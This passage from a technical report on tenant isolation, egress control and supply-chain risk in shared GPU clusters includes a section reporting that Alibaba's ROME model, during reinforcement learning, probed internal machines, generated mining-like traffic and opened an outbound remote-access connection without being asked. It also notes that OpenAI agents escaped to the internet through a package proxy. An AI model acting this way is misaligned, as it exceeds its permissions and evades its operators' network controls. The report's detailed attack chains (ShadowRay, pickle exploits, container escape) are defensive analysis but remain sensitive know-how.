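Metrics do not contain model weights, but they can reveal a lot about a business:

| What the testers could see | What a competitor or attacker could learn |
|---|---|
| GPU use and NVLink traffic | When a tenant is training, and how much of its hardware is idle |
| Number of requests to a language model and time to the first word of an answer | How busy a service is and how quickly it responds |
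| Names of Slurm projects and containers | What a tenant is working on, if the names are descriptive |
| Storage used by each directory | How much data a tenant has and how it organises it |
| Firewall and switch measurements | How the network is built and where it is under strain |
| Customers of companies that resell the GPUs | Who a reseller's clients are |

In this case, a tenant might have learned which model a neighbour was running by reading the container's name, whereas PAGE404 needed careful timing measurements to guess it.

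The records also revealed possible targets by showing which tenants ran Cockpit, a web page for administering Linux servers. Some of these copies may have had a known flaw, but the testers did not try to exploit it because they had no suitable server of their own. They say the key gave access to logs as well as metrics, though they list only measurements, names and machines. Access to logs would be worse, because programs sometimes write passwords or users' prompts into them.

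The provider could have prevented this by enforcing the separation between tenants where it stored the data. It could run a separate Prometheus for each tenant, or put a service in front of a shared one that identifies the tenant from its key and returns only that tenant's records. Then a mistake in the dashboard could at worst show an empty chart or the wrong selection of the tenant's own data. A tenant can test the separation by using its key to send a query without the dashboard's filters, if its contract allows this.

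### The operator's own access

The provider that kept a key with root access to every server in the cluster had also set no management key on its InfiniBand network. It confirmed that it routinely set up shared root logins across the cluster. Nanos and colleagues do not say whether the same key worked on other customers' clusters. If it did, anyone who stole it from one engineer's laptop would have had root access to every tenant's servers, however well the switches separated them.

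Operators have good reasons to log in to a tenant's machines, such as replacing a failing GPU during a long training run, but they don't need permanent access to do so. An operator can issue a login that works for one technician on one server for an hour, ask the tenant to approve it, and record what the technician does in a log that the tenant can read. The operator can also monitor the hardware from outside without root access, as NVIDIA's provisioning software does.

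Dashboards can give staff similar access. Nanos and colleagues consider it bad design if employees can use special privileges to open a tenant's logs or dashboards without the tenant's permission. They also object to keeping the operator's internal logs on the same system as tenants' logs. A fault in the tenants' view could then expose the operator's records, which describe the whole cluster.

### Who was responsible

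The operators caused most of the faults in these cases. They chose to expose kubelets to the internet, went two years without updating software and gave a customer's dashboard a key to every customer's data. Slow patching was a wider problem. Only a handful of the providers SemiAnalysis tested had an automated system for following security notices, and most of the others updated on a fixed schedule of a month or longer.

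Software defaults are partly responsible when an operator can follow the normal steps and end up with an unsafe system. NFS accepts unverified user numbers unless someone chooses a stricter mode, vCluster uses shared nodes by default, and Kubernetes lets containers connect freely until the operator restricts them. Slurm, by contrast, needs its key on the compute servers whatever the settings, so an operator who gives tenants root on a shared Slurm cluster is using the software in a way its design does not support.

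Customers did not cause any of the faults the audit found in these services, and they could not have seen most of them without running tests like those SemiAnalysis ran. They can still limit the damage by encrypting checkpoints before saving them to shared storage and by choosing project names that reveal little. Before signing a contract, they can ask whether other tenants' containers run on the same servers, and whether the monitoring system separates tenants' data in storage or only on the screen.

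The AI service on the shared cluster had a further duty because its customers' prompts depended on a provider the customers had not chosen. Those customers could do little except keep secrets out of their prompts and require a person's approval before their agents ran commands.

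## Outbound traffic: what may leave, and what scans can show

A tenant's data can leave the cluster even when every boundary between tenants works. Suppose the sixteen-server training job has its own VXLAN, InfiniBand partition and file system, but one of its software packages contains malicious code. That code can read a checkpoint and upload it to a server on the internet without reaching any other tenant. Conversely, tenants on a cluster with no internet connection may still be able to open each other's files. An operator therefore has to set and test controls on outbound traffic separately from controls between tenants.

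*Outbound traffic* (egress) is whatever a workload sends from its private environment to other systems, and several parties may want to limit it. A tenant wants to keep its own software from leaking data. The operator wants to stop tenants from attacking outsiders through its network. A hospital that shares patient records with researchers wants to know that neither they nor their programs can copy the records elsewhere.

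A tenant can restrict its jobs' outbound traffic with a firewall in its own operating system, as long as those jobs lack root. If the tenant itself has root, limits on its traffic must be enforced where it cannot change them, as with the rules for private networks.

### Ways to control what leaves

| Control | How it works | What it inspects | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-deny rule | A firewall blocks every connection that no other rule permits | Addresses, ports and direction | The people who write the exceptions, and the device that applies them |
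| Allow-list | The operator or tenant lists the destinations that stay open | Addresses or site names | Every destination on the list |
| Proxy | One program makes outside connections on behalf of the workloads | Site names, users, amounts of data and, if it decrypts the traffic, contents | The proxy's software and the staff who run it |
| Local package mirror | Workloads install software from a copy inside the cluster | Names and versions of packages | The packages' makers, and whoever chose the packages |
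| Human check on outputs | A person approves results before release | The results themselves | The reviewer's skill and honesty |

A default-deny rule is safer than a list of forbidden destinations, because an attacker can rent a new address in minutes. But the rule often still allows name lookups, which turn site names into addresses, because most programs need them. Malicious code can hide small amounts of data in the names it looks up. The operator can close this gap by answering lookups only for names on the allow-list.

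Allow-lists tend to block less than they appear to. A job that may download from a public code repository can usually upload there too, if malicious code in the job includes credentials for an attacker's account. An allow-list based on network addresses is even looser, since one address at a large hosting company can serve many unrelated sites.

A proxy can distinguish uploads from downloads, but it can't read most traffic because the traffic is encrypted. To read it, the proxy has to decrypt each message and encrypt it again, which gives whoever runs the proxy access to the tenant's passwords and data. Even then, it can't read a file that the sender encrypted beforehand. The proxy is also a target because it has connections on both sides of the barrier. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got out to the internet by attacking a package proxy.

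Proxies can also keep credentials away from the workload. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to run AI agents submitted by users* (2026) describes OpenShell, a sandbox that blocks outbound connections by default. When an agent calls an AI model, software outside the sandbox removes any credentials the agent supplied and adds the real ones, so the agent never receives real credentials it could leak. NVIDIA claims that misbehaviour in one sandbox cannot spread to another, but offers no tests to support this. Part of the protection comes from the server's own kernel, so OpenShell is better suited to a tenant restraining its own agents than to an operator restraining a tenant with root.

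Staff can fill a fixed package mirror in advance or run a *read-through cache*, which fetches a package from the public source when a workload first requests it. The cache is more convenient, but it forwards part of each request outside the cluster. Neither option protects against a malicious package.

Human checks work best on small results. For example, a reviewer can refuse a table in which one cell describes only two patients. Nobody can read billions of model weights this way, and a trained model may have memorised some of its training records, so reviewers approving a model for release have to rely on tests for memorised data or on rules about who may receive the model.

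An operator can also limit how much data leaves per second. If a file has *s* bytes and the connection carries *r* bits per second, the transfer takes:

time = 8 × *s* / *r*

A one-terabyte checkpoint would take 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second and about nine days at 10 megabits per second. A low limit on outbound bandwidth therefore gives staff time to notice that a model is being stolen, but it would not stop a password from leaving, because a password fits in a single packet.

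All these controls fail if the tenant applies them to only some of its machines, because a restricted server may be able to pass data over the back-end network or through shared storage to another server with internet access. The back-end route is easy to overlook because host firewalls don't filter RDMA traffic. The outbound rules therefore need to cover every machine the restricted server can reach.

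### FRIDGE on Isambard-AI

A *trusted research environment* is a closed computing system where approved researchers study sensitive data, such as medical records. O'Reilly (2026) points out in *FRIDGE* that few of these environments are supercomputers, and that most supercomputers don't meet their rules. FRIDGE is a system that lets an existing research environment send jobs to a supercomputer while enforcing its own rules there. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, leads the project with three universities, according to DARE UK's *FRIDGE*. Watson and colleagues deployed it on Isambard-AI.

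FRIDGE has two networks, each with its own Kubernetes cluster. The *access cluster* receives requests from the researchers' home environment. The *isolated cluster* holds the sensitive data and runs the jobs, and it has no direct connection to the public internet. The Alan Turing Institute permits only three kinds of connection between the two networks:

- A proxy in the access network passes administrators' commands to the isolated cluster's control plane.
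- The FRIDGE proxy passes researchers' requests to the FRIDGE API, a program in the isolated cluster that accepts jobs and data.
- The isolated cluster's container runtime fetches images from a store in the access network.

Only the image requests start on the isolated side. The access network, in turn, may open outside connections only to selected image registries.

A job passes through the system as follows:

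1. A researcher with permission to submit jobs works in the home environment and sends a request from there. The request travels through an encrypted tunnel to the FRIDGE proxy, which accepts only keys that the home environment's operator has approved.
2. The FRIDGE API hands the job to a workflow manager, which starts it in a Kubernetes namespace reserved for jobs.
3. The container runtime fetches the job's image from the store. The job reads its data from one storage area, which it cannot change, and writes its results to another.
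4. The researcher downloads the results through the FRIDGE API into the home environment, whose operator decides what may leave from there.

Someone outside the isolated network collects the job's results, so the job never has to open a connection to deliver them. The firewall can therefore block nearly all connections that start inside the network.

Watson and colleagues also used this cluster to host a language model with 405 billion parameters on two servers. The recommended way to use Ray, the program that spread the model across the servers, is to install extra software when a job starts. The team instead built the software into the image and loaded the model weights beforehand, mainly because large downloads would have delayed the start. The same preparation suits a cluster that cannot download anything from the internet.

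#### Who administers which part

The Alan Turing Institute divides the work among several parties, none of whom controls the whole system:

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| The host, which runs the supercomputer | Hardware, networks, separation from other tenants and management of both Kubernetes clusters |
| The home environment's operator | The FRIDGE software, user accounts, encryption, approval of researchers and checks on outputs |
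| Researchers who submit jobs | Their container images, job descriptions and downloads of results |
| The data's owner | Which projects may use the data, and on what conditions |

The host's administrators are not supposed to have access to the research environment, and Watson and colleagues describe the tenancy as opaque to the host. But the host manages the clusters, including Kubernetes, and the hardware beneath them. FRIDGE encrypts stored data but can get the keys from Kubernetes, so a dishonest administrator could probably reach the data. FRIDGE relies on agreed duties and oversight to protect against the host, rather than on the kind of encryption that confidential computing offers.

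Sensitive data should arrive only after the home environment's administrator has confirmed that the *lockdown*, the settings that close the networks, is complete. The host first builds the two clusters, then applies the lockdown when the administrator asks for it. The administrator can check the lockdown by trying several forbidden connections from inside the isolated cluster, which is better evidence than a message from the host.

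The image store caches images from permitted public registries, and researchers can add their own. It is described as a store of approved images, but the approval covers registries and people, so a trusted researcher can still bring in a poisoned package by accident. FRIDGE mainly limits what such a package could do with the data.

#### Does a breakout leave a way out?

The institute claims that even an attacker who escapes from a container and takes over a server in the isolated cluster would have no way to steal data. This is plausible for ordinary network traffic, because the isolated network has a separate firewall that does not depend on the container.

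The claim is too strong. The image store is a read-through cache, so an attacker on a compromised server might hide data in the names of the images it requests. This would be slow, but enough to leak a password or a few patient records. The operator could close this route by allowing only a fixed list of images.

RDMA is a larger concern. The institute's rules require jobs to run without special privileges, but jobs that use Slingshot on Isambard-AI run in the namespace that permits privileged containers. If an attacker took over a server there, the switches' checks might be the only thing stopping them from sending data over Slingshot to other parts of the supercomputer, because the firewall would not see the traffic. Watson and colleagues tested a typical research job but do not report trying to send data out of the isolated network.

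### Three kinds of scan

People use the word "scan" for three activities with different purposes. An *outbound scan* systematically probes from inside an environment to find which outside machines and services are reachable. Operators also scan the traffic passing through their networks, and outsiders scan the internet for machines that respond.

| Activity | Who does it, and where | What a finding proves | What an empty result means |
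|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound scan | A tenant or auditor, from inside its own environment | The environment can reach a machine that should be closed to it | These probes did not get through |
| Traffic inspection | The operator, at a gateway, switch or DPU | A server sent traffic that matched a rule | No traffic matched the rules at the points inspected |
| Internet scan | An outsider, from the public internet | A service answered at that address and time | Nothing answered this scanner |

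None of the three can replace another. A cluster that looks invisible from the internet may have no separation between its tenants. Blocking traffic between tenants also doesn't ensure that a tenant's monitoring page is unreachable from the internet.

### Probing the walls from inside

Reaching even one neighbour's machine shows that a boundary has failed. For example, SemiAnalysis's testers queried an InfiniBand network and got a list of 532 endpoints. The tester first has to rule out services the operator shares on purpose, such as storage and name servers. Reaching a neighbour's machine does not prove that the tester could read its data.

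An empty scan result can have many causes other than a sound boundary. The neighbour's machines may have been off, or the neighbour's own firewall may have dropped the probe. The tester may have scanned the wrong address range, or sent ordinary packets when the open path was RDMA. Simple test messages failed on the cluster where Nanos and colleagues could discover 80 machines, so a tester who relied only on such messages might have concluded that the network was closed.

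The number of servers matters as well. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of a cluster's servers and the tester probes from *n* servers chosen at random, the chance of missing it is approximately:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of a large cluster's servers have a fault, a tester with sixteen randomly chosen servers would miss it about 85 percent of the time. The tester would need about 300 servers for a 95 percent chance of finding it. But a tenant cannot choose its servers at random. They may all be in one group of racks that the operator configured together, in which case even a large test reveals little about the rest of the cluster.

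An auditor can make an empty scan result more informative by controlling both ends of the connection. The auditor can place a machine in each of two accounts on the same cloud and first check that the target answers a connection the operator permits. If the forbidden connection then fails, the auditor knows that the target was live. To test internet access in the same way, the auditor can set up a receiving machine outside and try to reach it by every kind of connection a workload might use, including name lookups. The operator should repeat these tests after every change to the network, since each result applies only to the settings in force at the time.

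### What an operator can see in outbound traffic

Inspecting traffic shows an operator which paths a workload actually uses, so the operator doesn't have to guess which ones it might try. Even when the contents are encrypted, the operator can see the destination, timing and amount of data. A server that contacts thousands of addresses within minutes is probably scanning. Long-lived connections to known mining services suggest that someone is using the accelerators to mine cryptocurrency.

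These signs are less useful against careful theft. A program that copies a checkpoint to a storage service the tenant already uses can look like a backup. The operator may also raise false alarms, because a program that collects web pages for training data legitimately contacts many addresses. An inspection point on the front-end network receives no back-end RDMA traffic. Back-end switches can count the data each port carries, but high counts are normal during training.

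#### The alerts from Alibaba's training servers

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on Alibaba's AI agent model ROME, describes a case in which inspection worked. The developers were training the model by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward as the model attempts tasks. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts flagged attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

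The developers first suspected an intruder or a mistake in the outbound rules. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. They compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model used tools and ran code. They also found in the logs that the model had started the steps that led to the traffic. These steps were neither requested in its tasks nor needed to complete them.

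The match in time would be weak evidence by itself, since a model in this kind of training runs code very often. The logs make the explanation much stronger because they record the model's own commands. But the paper does not give the number or dates of the alerts, or any log extracts, so readers have to rely on the company's investigation of its own system.

The firewall could show which servers had sent the traffic, but the developers needed the training records to identify the model as the source. Alibaba had both, but a cloud company with an outside customer would have only the firewall alerts and would need the customer's help to tell a misbehaving model from a break-in. It might have to cut off the server before it knew the cause.

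The paper also reports that the model opened and used a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, but does not list this connection among the alerts. A firewall that filters only incoming connections would not have stopped it, because the connection began inside. Since the connection worked, the machine cannot have been behind a default-deny rule with a short list of trusted destinations. Such a rule would probably have blocked the connection and recorded the attempt.

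### What outsiders found on the internet

Between March and May 2026, the security company Lava ran four scans for DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program that publishes GPU measurements for monitoring systems to collect. It found more than 2,000 servers, belonging to nearly 300 organisations, on which anyone on the internet could read these measurements without a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*. The measurements covered more than 12,000 different GPUs, including B300, H200 and H100 models and consumer cards. Lava valued the GPUs at about $100 million.

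The measurements revealed each GPU's exact model and identifier, how busy it was and whether it had errors. Lava also found 12,096 public servers that published details of their InfiniBand or RoCE network cards through Node Exporter, which reports on a server's hardware and operating system. Some published their exact firmware and kernel versions, so an attacker could look up known flaws without sending the servers any suspicious packets.

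#### Who had exposed the tools

Voltage Park, a GPU cloud, had the largest group of publicly accessible monitoring servers, with 672 running Node Exporter and 71 running DCGM Exporter. Customers controlled their own machines, and the company confirmed that they had installed all the DCGM Exporter copies and most of the Node Exporter ones. Its security team contacted those customers.

The 71 confirmed cases are fewer than 4 percent of the DCGM Exporter servers Lava found, so they do not establish who was responsible for the rest. Some of the others were on customers' machines at Lambda, Northern Data and DigitalOcean. DigitalOcean's *How to Enable GPU Metrics on GPU Droplets with DCGM* has customers start the exporter themselves, with a command that connects it directly to the server's own network. Outsiders can then reach it unless a firewall blocks them. A customer following the guide could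 therefore expose a server without intending to, though the guide is not evidence that anyone did.

In Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*, Lava's technology chief, Yakir Kadkoda, says both sides are at fault, because providers add capacity faster than they can secure it and customers often do not know what they are exposing. A provider could prevent most of these cases by blocking incoming connections to new servers until the customer allows them. An outbound default-deny rule might not help, because firewalls usually let a server reply to a connection that someone else started.

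#### A flaw in the monitoring program

About a quarter of the exposed servers also offered the exporter's *profiling* pages, which developers use to see which parts of a program use the most time and memory. Someone without a password could send enough simultaneous requests to these pages to exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it. The operator would then be unable to monitor the GPUs' condition, and the extra load could slow training on the same server.

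Lava first assumed that careless operators had turned on the profiling pages, but then found that they were on by default in NVIDIA's official, unmodified version. Customers or providers had still connected the exporter to the internet. NVIDIA rated the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, at 8.2 out of 10 and published a notice on 28 July 2026. Version 4.8.2 fixes it, and current versions leave profiling off by default. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) listed no known attacks when the notice appeared.

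AMD's equivalent program had a more dangerous flaw. It accepted connections on any network address, so a remote attacker could change the GPUs' settings, according to *CVE-2026-0481* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Operators may overlook such risks if they treat monitoring programs as harmless because they only report numbers.

#### What Lava's scans cannot show

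Lava counts only the servers that answered, so its figures do not show what share of all GPU servers is exposed. Nor can every server's owner or location be determined from them with certainty. In October, Lava reported 32 B300 GPUs at internet addresses in China, where US export rules restrict such chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, Lava cautioned that a proxy or tunnel could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China.

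Published counts of exposed GPUs in China also differ. Help Net Security gives 1,967 and The Vanguard USA gives 4,724, and neither explains the gap. Lava may have used later scans or assigned addresses to countries differently. It is safer to read either figure as the number of GPUs behind addresses that appear Chinese than as the number of GPUs in China.

Nearly 60 percent of the GPUs were idle when Lava observed them. A job that was loading data or waiting between steps would also have looked idle, so Lava warns against applying the figure to the whole industry.

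Lava did not test separation between tenants either. A public exporter exposes one customer's measurements to anyone, even if every boundary around that customer works. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) describes a related scan that found a more direct threat to those boundaries. The scan found 36,872 BMCs reachable from the public internet, and about two-thirds of them gave out data from which an attacker could try to recover the password. At one US provider of bare-metal GPU servers, the researchers recovered the passwords of two BMCs, and the provider closed the exposure after they reported it.

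## Training code from third parties

A tenant with its own servers, networks and storage still runs a lot of code that its staff did not write. Its container images, training scripts, datasets, model files and *reinforcement-learning environments* (programs that set a model tasks during training and score its attempts) may come from public sites. The *tenant boundary* keeps such code away from other customers, while a *job boundary* would keep it away from the same tenant's other jobs, passwords and files. A cluster where every job runs as root with the same logins has no job boundary.

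A strong outer boundary does not help against code already inside it. In November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, to run code on a server at the AI company NEAR AI. Confidential computing protected customers' requests from the server's operator. According to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026), the attacker could still have watched requests during processing, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI acknowledged that the protection does not cover flaws in the software it encloses.

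### Why training processes trust one another

A training job on 128 accelerators usually runs one process for each. The processes find each other through a small shared store, which one of them hosts at an address the others know. In the simplest arrangement, each process then computes a *gradient*, the change to the model's weights that its share of the data suggests, and all of them apply the average:

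average = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

No process checks whether another's gradient is correct. A hostile process can shift the average by *d* by adding *n* × *d* to its own gradient, or 128 × *d* in this job. Many training programs limit the size of each update, which makes sudden sabotage harder, but a small shift repeated over thousands of steps could still work.

According to PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* for release 2.6.0, the distributed features that connect a job's processes have no authorisation and send messages unencrypted, to save time. They accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive without checking it. Anyone who can reach the job's network can therefore run code with the rights of the user who started the job. If the job runs as root, that code has full control of whatever the job's processes can reach as root. vLLM, a program for serving language models,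 uses the same features between servers, and its documentation repeats the warning.

Updates may not close this path, because PyTorch's developers built it on purpose. In *CVE-2024-48063*, the Linux distribution Debian calls a report of code execution through one of these features a "non issue" because PyTorch documents the feature as for internal use only.

Most of the data in a large job travels between accelerators by RDMA, normally unencrypted, so a compromised network card or switch on the route could read or change it.

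Operators can at least separate jobs on the back-end network. The Slingshot identifiers that Watson and colleagues used on Isambard-AI can also separate two jobs from the same tenant. The design includes a mode that lets chosen jobs share an identifier, but the team's version did not yet support it.

### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

Ray, the program that spread a language model across servers on Isambard-AI, can also distribute training. Ray's *Security* explains that Ray expects a safe network and trusted code, and does not try to isolate jobs in one cluster or control what each developer may do there. Anyone who can reach its dashboard or job service can run code on the cluster. Ray's developers tell users to enforce isolation outside Ray and to run workloads on separate clusters if they need protection from each other.

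Many Ray users ignored the guidance to restrict network access. In March 2024 the security company Oligo described ShadowRay, a campaign in which attackers submitted jobs to Ray clusters exposed to the internet. The job service required no password, and Ray's developers disputed that this was a flaw, so there was no patch to install.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, report a second campaign by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. It worked roughly as follows:

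1. The attackers sent many Ray servers a job that contacted an outside address. The servers that obeyed revealed themselves as usable.
2. A further job asked Ray for a list of the live servers in the cluster, then used Ray's own scheduler to start malware on each of them.
3. The malware mined cryptocurrency. It took about 60 percent of the processors to avoid attention, and on one cluster the dashboard reported no GPU use while a hidden program held 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory.
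4. A scheduled task downloaded the malware again every 15 minutes. The attackers also searched for AWS credentials and added their own login key to compromised machines.

Ray's scheduler ran the attackers' code on other servers in the cluster, so they didn't have to break into each one. A default-deny outbound rule would have blocked the signal in the first step and the later downloads.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in November 2025, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers run to attract attackers. They describe the increase as tenfold, which is too small for a rise from a few thousand. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from reporting a large number, but the malware and the captured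 job histories are good evidence that the attacks were real.

These campaigns tested the assumption about the network. None involved one job attacking another in a cluster that outsiders could not reach. Still, spreading requires only access to Ray's scheduler, which a job inside the cluster already has.

A private network does not always keep outsiders away from Ray either. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes an attack on developers who run Ray and visit a malicious website in Firefox or Safari. The site's domain name first points to the attacker's server and then to the developer's own machine, so the browser lets the page's code send commands to Ray. Ray blocked requests that were identified as coming from a browser, but code on a web page could change that identification. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* adds that the same attack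 can reach other Ray machines on the developer's network.

Ray 2.52.0 fixed this flaw in November 2025, but attackers were still finding unpatched copies the following summer. On 17 August 2026, CISA confirmed the attacks and gave US federal agencies three days to update Ray or stop using it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

The same release introduced password-like tokens. Saglam (2025), writing for Ray's developer, Anyscale, acknowledges in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that Ray had not previously enforced any login for its dashboard. The new check is off by default, according to Ray's *Token Authentication*. When a tenant turns it on, the whole cluster uses a single fixed token. This keeps out strangers who have only the address, but it doesn't distinguish between jobs, and a hostile job running as the same user could probably read the token.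 Platforms can add further protection, as Red Hat's OpenShift AI now does by placing network isolation and authentication around each Ray cluster by default.

### Model files and datasets that run code

Many model files are closer to programs than to data. Python's *pickle* format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it, and an instruction can make Python call a named function. An attacker can name the function that runs system commands, so the victim's program executes the attacker's command while loading the file, before anyone has used the model.

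PyTorch's `weights_only` setting permits only the few functions needed to rebuild weights and similar simple data. It has been on by default since version 2.6, but researchers have found ways around it:

- OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) covers a critical flaw that let a model file run code in earlier versions, even with the setting on.
- OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) covers another, in which a crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory and perhaps run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed it.
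- ez-lbz (2026), in *pytorch PyTorch 2.10.0 Release deserialize*, reported that version 2.10.0 could return to the unsafe method when it loaded a .pt2 file, PyTorch's format for exported models. The file itself could request this, and the loading function offered no way to refuse. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) recorded a public exploit and no response yet from PyTorch's developers.

The setting is worth using, but a tenant should not load a pickle file from a stranger on a machine with valuable credentials just because the setting is on. Scanning the file first is no safer if it is the only defence. In December 2025, researchers disclosed three critical flaws that let malicious models past Picklescan, a common scanner, according to The Hacker News' *PyTorch*.

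Hugging Face's *Safetensors* format is a better choice. A Safetensors file holds only numbers and their names, types and shapes, so it contains no code to run. But converting an old pickle file to Safetensors may still involve loading the pickle file. According to The Hacker News, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to hijack Hugging Face's conversion service and then propose changes to any model on the site in the service's name. A tenant should do such conversions in a throwaway container with no credentials or network access.

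Safetensors protects only the weights. Some models come with their own Python code, which Hugging Face's software runs only if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. Datasets used to come with loading scripts too, but Hugging Face's datasets library dropped support for them in version 4.0, in 2025. Formats such as Parquet store the data without a script. Even programs that only display or sort a dataset can have flaws. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a dataset's description file ran code on the company's servers.

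### One hostile job in a private cluster

Suppose the tenant with sixteen servers downloads a reinforcement-learning environment, and one of the packages it installs is hostile. The job runs as root in containers on four of the servers. The operator has separated this tenant perfectly from its neighbours. Inside the cluster, the job could proceed like this:

| What the job does | Why it succeeds | The change that would stop this step |
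|---|---|---|
| Installs the hostile package | It fetches whatever version the public site offers | Install only packages whose digital fingerprints are on an approved list |
| Reads keys from its environment variables | Every job receives the tenant's general keys | Give each job a short-lived key for its own data |
| Takes over the server | The container can send commands to Docker on the host | Remove Docker's control socket from the container |
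| Collects cloud credentials | The metadata service answers any program on the server | Block jobs from reaching the service |
| Logs in to the other twelve servers | All sixteen accept the same root key | Remove the shared key and let the scheduler start processes |
| Copies or destroys every checkpoint | Every job can open the whole file system | Let the job open only its own dataset, which it cannot change, and an empty output directory |

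An attack can begin without a careless engineer. In March 2026, attackers altered Trivy, a security scanner. The automated system of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models, downloaded the altered copy without checking its fingerprint. The altered scanner took cloud keys, login keys, Kubernetes tokens and environment variables. 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) reports that the attackers collected credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, and that some of the credentials still worked nearly five months later.

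Short-lived keys would have limited that damage. Wiz traced two keys that attackers stole through one AI platform in autumn 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Someone tested both keys within 30 minutes of the theft, but heavy use began on the fourth day for one and after seven days for the other. Together they ran up more than $100,000 in charges at list prices. Keys that lasted only a day would have expired before the heavy use began, although they would not have stopped a thief who acted immediately. The second key already had restrictions, but more than a million calls with it succeeded.

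Researchers at the security company Sysdig observed the third step in an attack. The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE Ransomware Targets AI Model Files in Langflow RCE Attack* (2026) describes an attacker who used an AI agent to enter a container through an old flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The attacker searched the container for credentials and found Docker's control socket. A program with access to this socket can make Docker start a new container with access to all the host's files, which amounts to root on the host. Tenants sometimes add the socket to a container so that a job can build images. A hostile image may not need the socket if the server has a flaw like the one in NVIDIA's container toolkit.

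The *metadata service* is a web service at a fixed local address where a cloud machine can look up facts about itself and obtain temporary credentials for other cloud services. Some clouds require a program to request a session token first. This stops an attacker who can only trick a web server into forwarding a single request, but code running on the machine can make both requests. Limiting replies to the host helps if containers have their own network, but training containers often use the host's network for speed. A tenant can avoid the problem by attaching no cloud permissions to its training machines, which leaves no credentials to collect. Not every bare-metal cluster offers the service.

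Shared root logins, like those Nanos and colleagues found on one cluster, exist because many programs start a job by logging in to each server the job uses. The scheduler can start the job's processes instead. A hostile job might still reach other jobs' PyTorch or Ray processes over the network, so the tenant also has to restrict connections between jobs.

A hostile job can do the most harm through storage. The ENCFORGE program from the Langflow attack encrypts about 180 types of file, including PyTorch checkpoints, Safetensors weights and Parquet datasets, so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. The program cannot send data out, so outbound controls would not have protected the files once it was running. Backups that the job could not delete would have let the owner recover them. Sysdig reported only one session, which is too little to establish how often attackers use the program.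 The storage system itself has to enforce the limits on which directories each tenant can access.

Each change blocks one step of an attack, and an attacker may find a way around it. A job that cannot open the shared file system might still reach the same checkpoints with a general storage key from its environment variables. A tenant that cannot make all the changes can run third-party code on a few separate servers with their own logins and storage. Those servers may sit idle between jobs, but the tenant no longer has to foresee every route an attacker might take.

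### Managed training and hosting services

Some services run customers' models and training jobs on a shared platform. Every job comes from an untrusted customer, so the boundary between jobs is also the boundary between tenants.

Wiz tested this boundary at three companies in a year-long project presented in August 2024. Its researchers uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, escaped from the containers and moved through the services. They say they reached millions of private models, datasets and pieces of code, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). The companies worked with Wiz to fix the flaws, though TechTarget does not describe the fixes. Wiz, which sells cloud security, concluded that containers alone do not separate customers well enough, and the later container escapes support this.

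The 2024 repairs did not end security problems across the industry. In October and early November 2026, at least 14 platforms where developers build and host AI applications reported security incidents, according to Infobae. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* later put the number at 15. The affected platforms included NVIDIA's Brev and, according to Inc. Russia, the training platform Lightning AI. Wiz found no flaw common to all the cases and too little evidence to blame one group. In several cases, the attackers sought customers' keys for AI models, which the platforms kept in environment variables.

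Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, had two breaches. On 6 October it discovered that someone had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of customers' evaluation jobs. At that point it had found no sign that anyone had accessed models or training data. The second breach began at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. On 24 October the attackers used their access there to enter the development systems and run their own workload, which exposed more customer data, according to Inc. Russia.

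Model weights and datasets were among the losses. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) mentions stolen datasets and unfinished models in its account of the first breach, but Fireworks' statement of 9 November, as reported by Inc. Russia, links them to the second. The harm also reached people who had no dealings with Fireworks. Uber had to notify almost 150,000 drivers, and the attackers obtained transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI assistant, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. Customers of a managed service therefore also depend on its underlying cloud providers, whose names they may not know.

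The breach at Railway is the clearest reported case of a failed boundary between jobs. Railway hosts ordinary applications and does not specialise in training, but it also runs strangers' code, because it builds customers' programs on shared virtual machines. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that attackers used a previously unknown flaw to partly escape the file isolation on these machines and read a credential belonging to the host.

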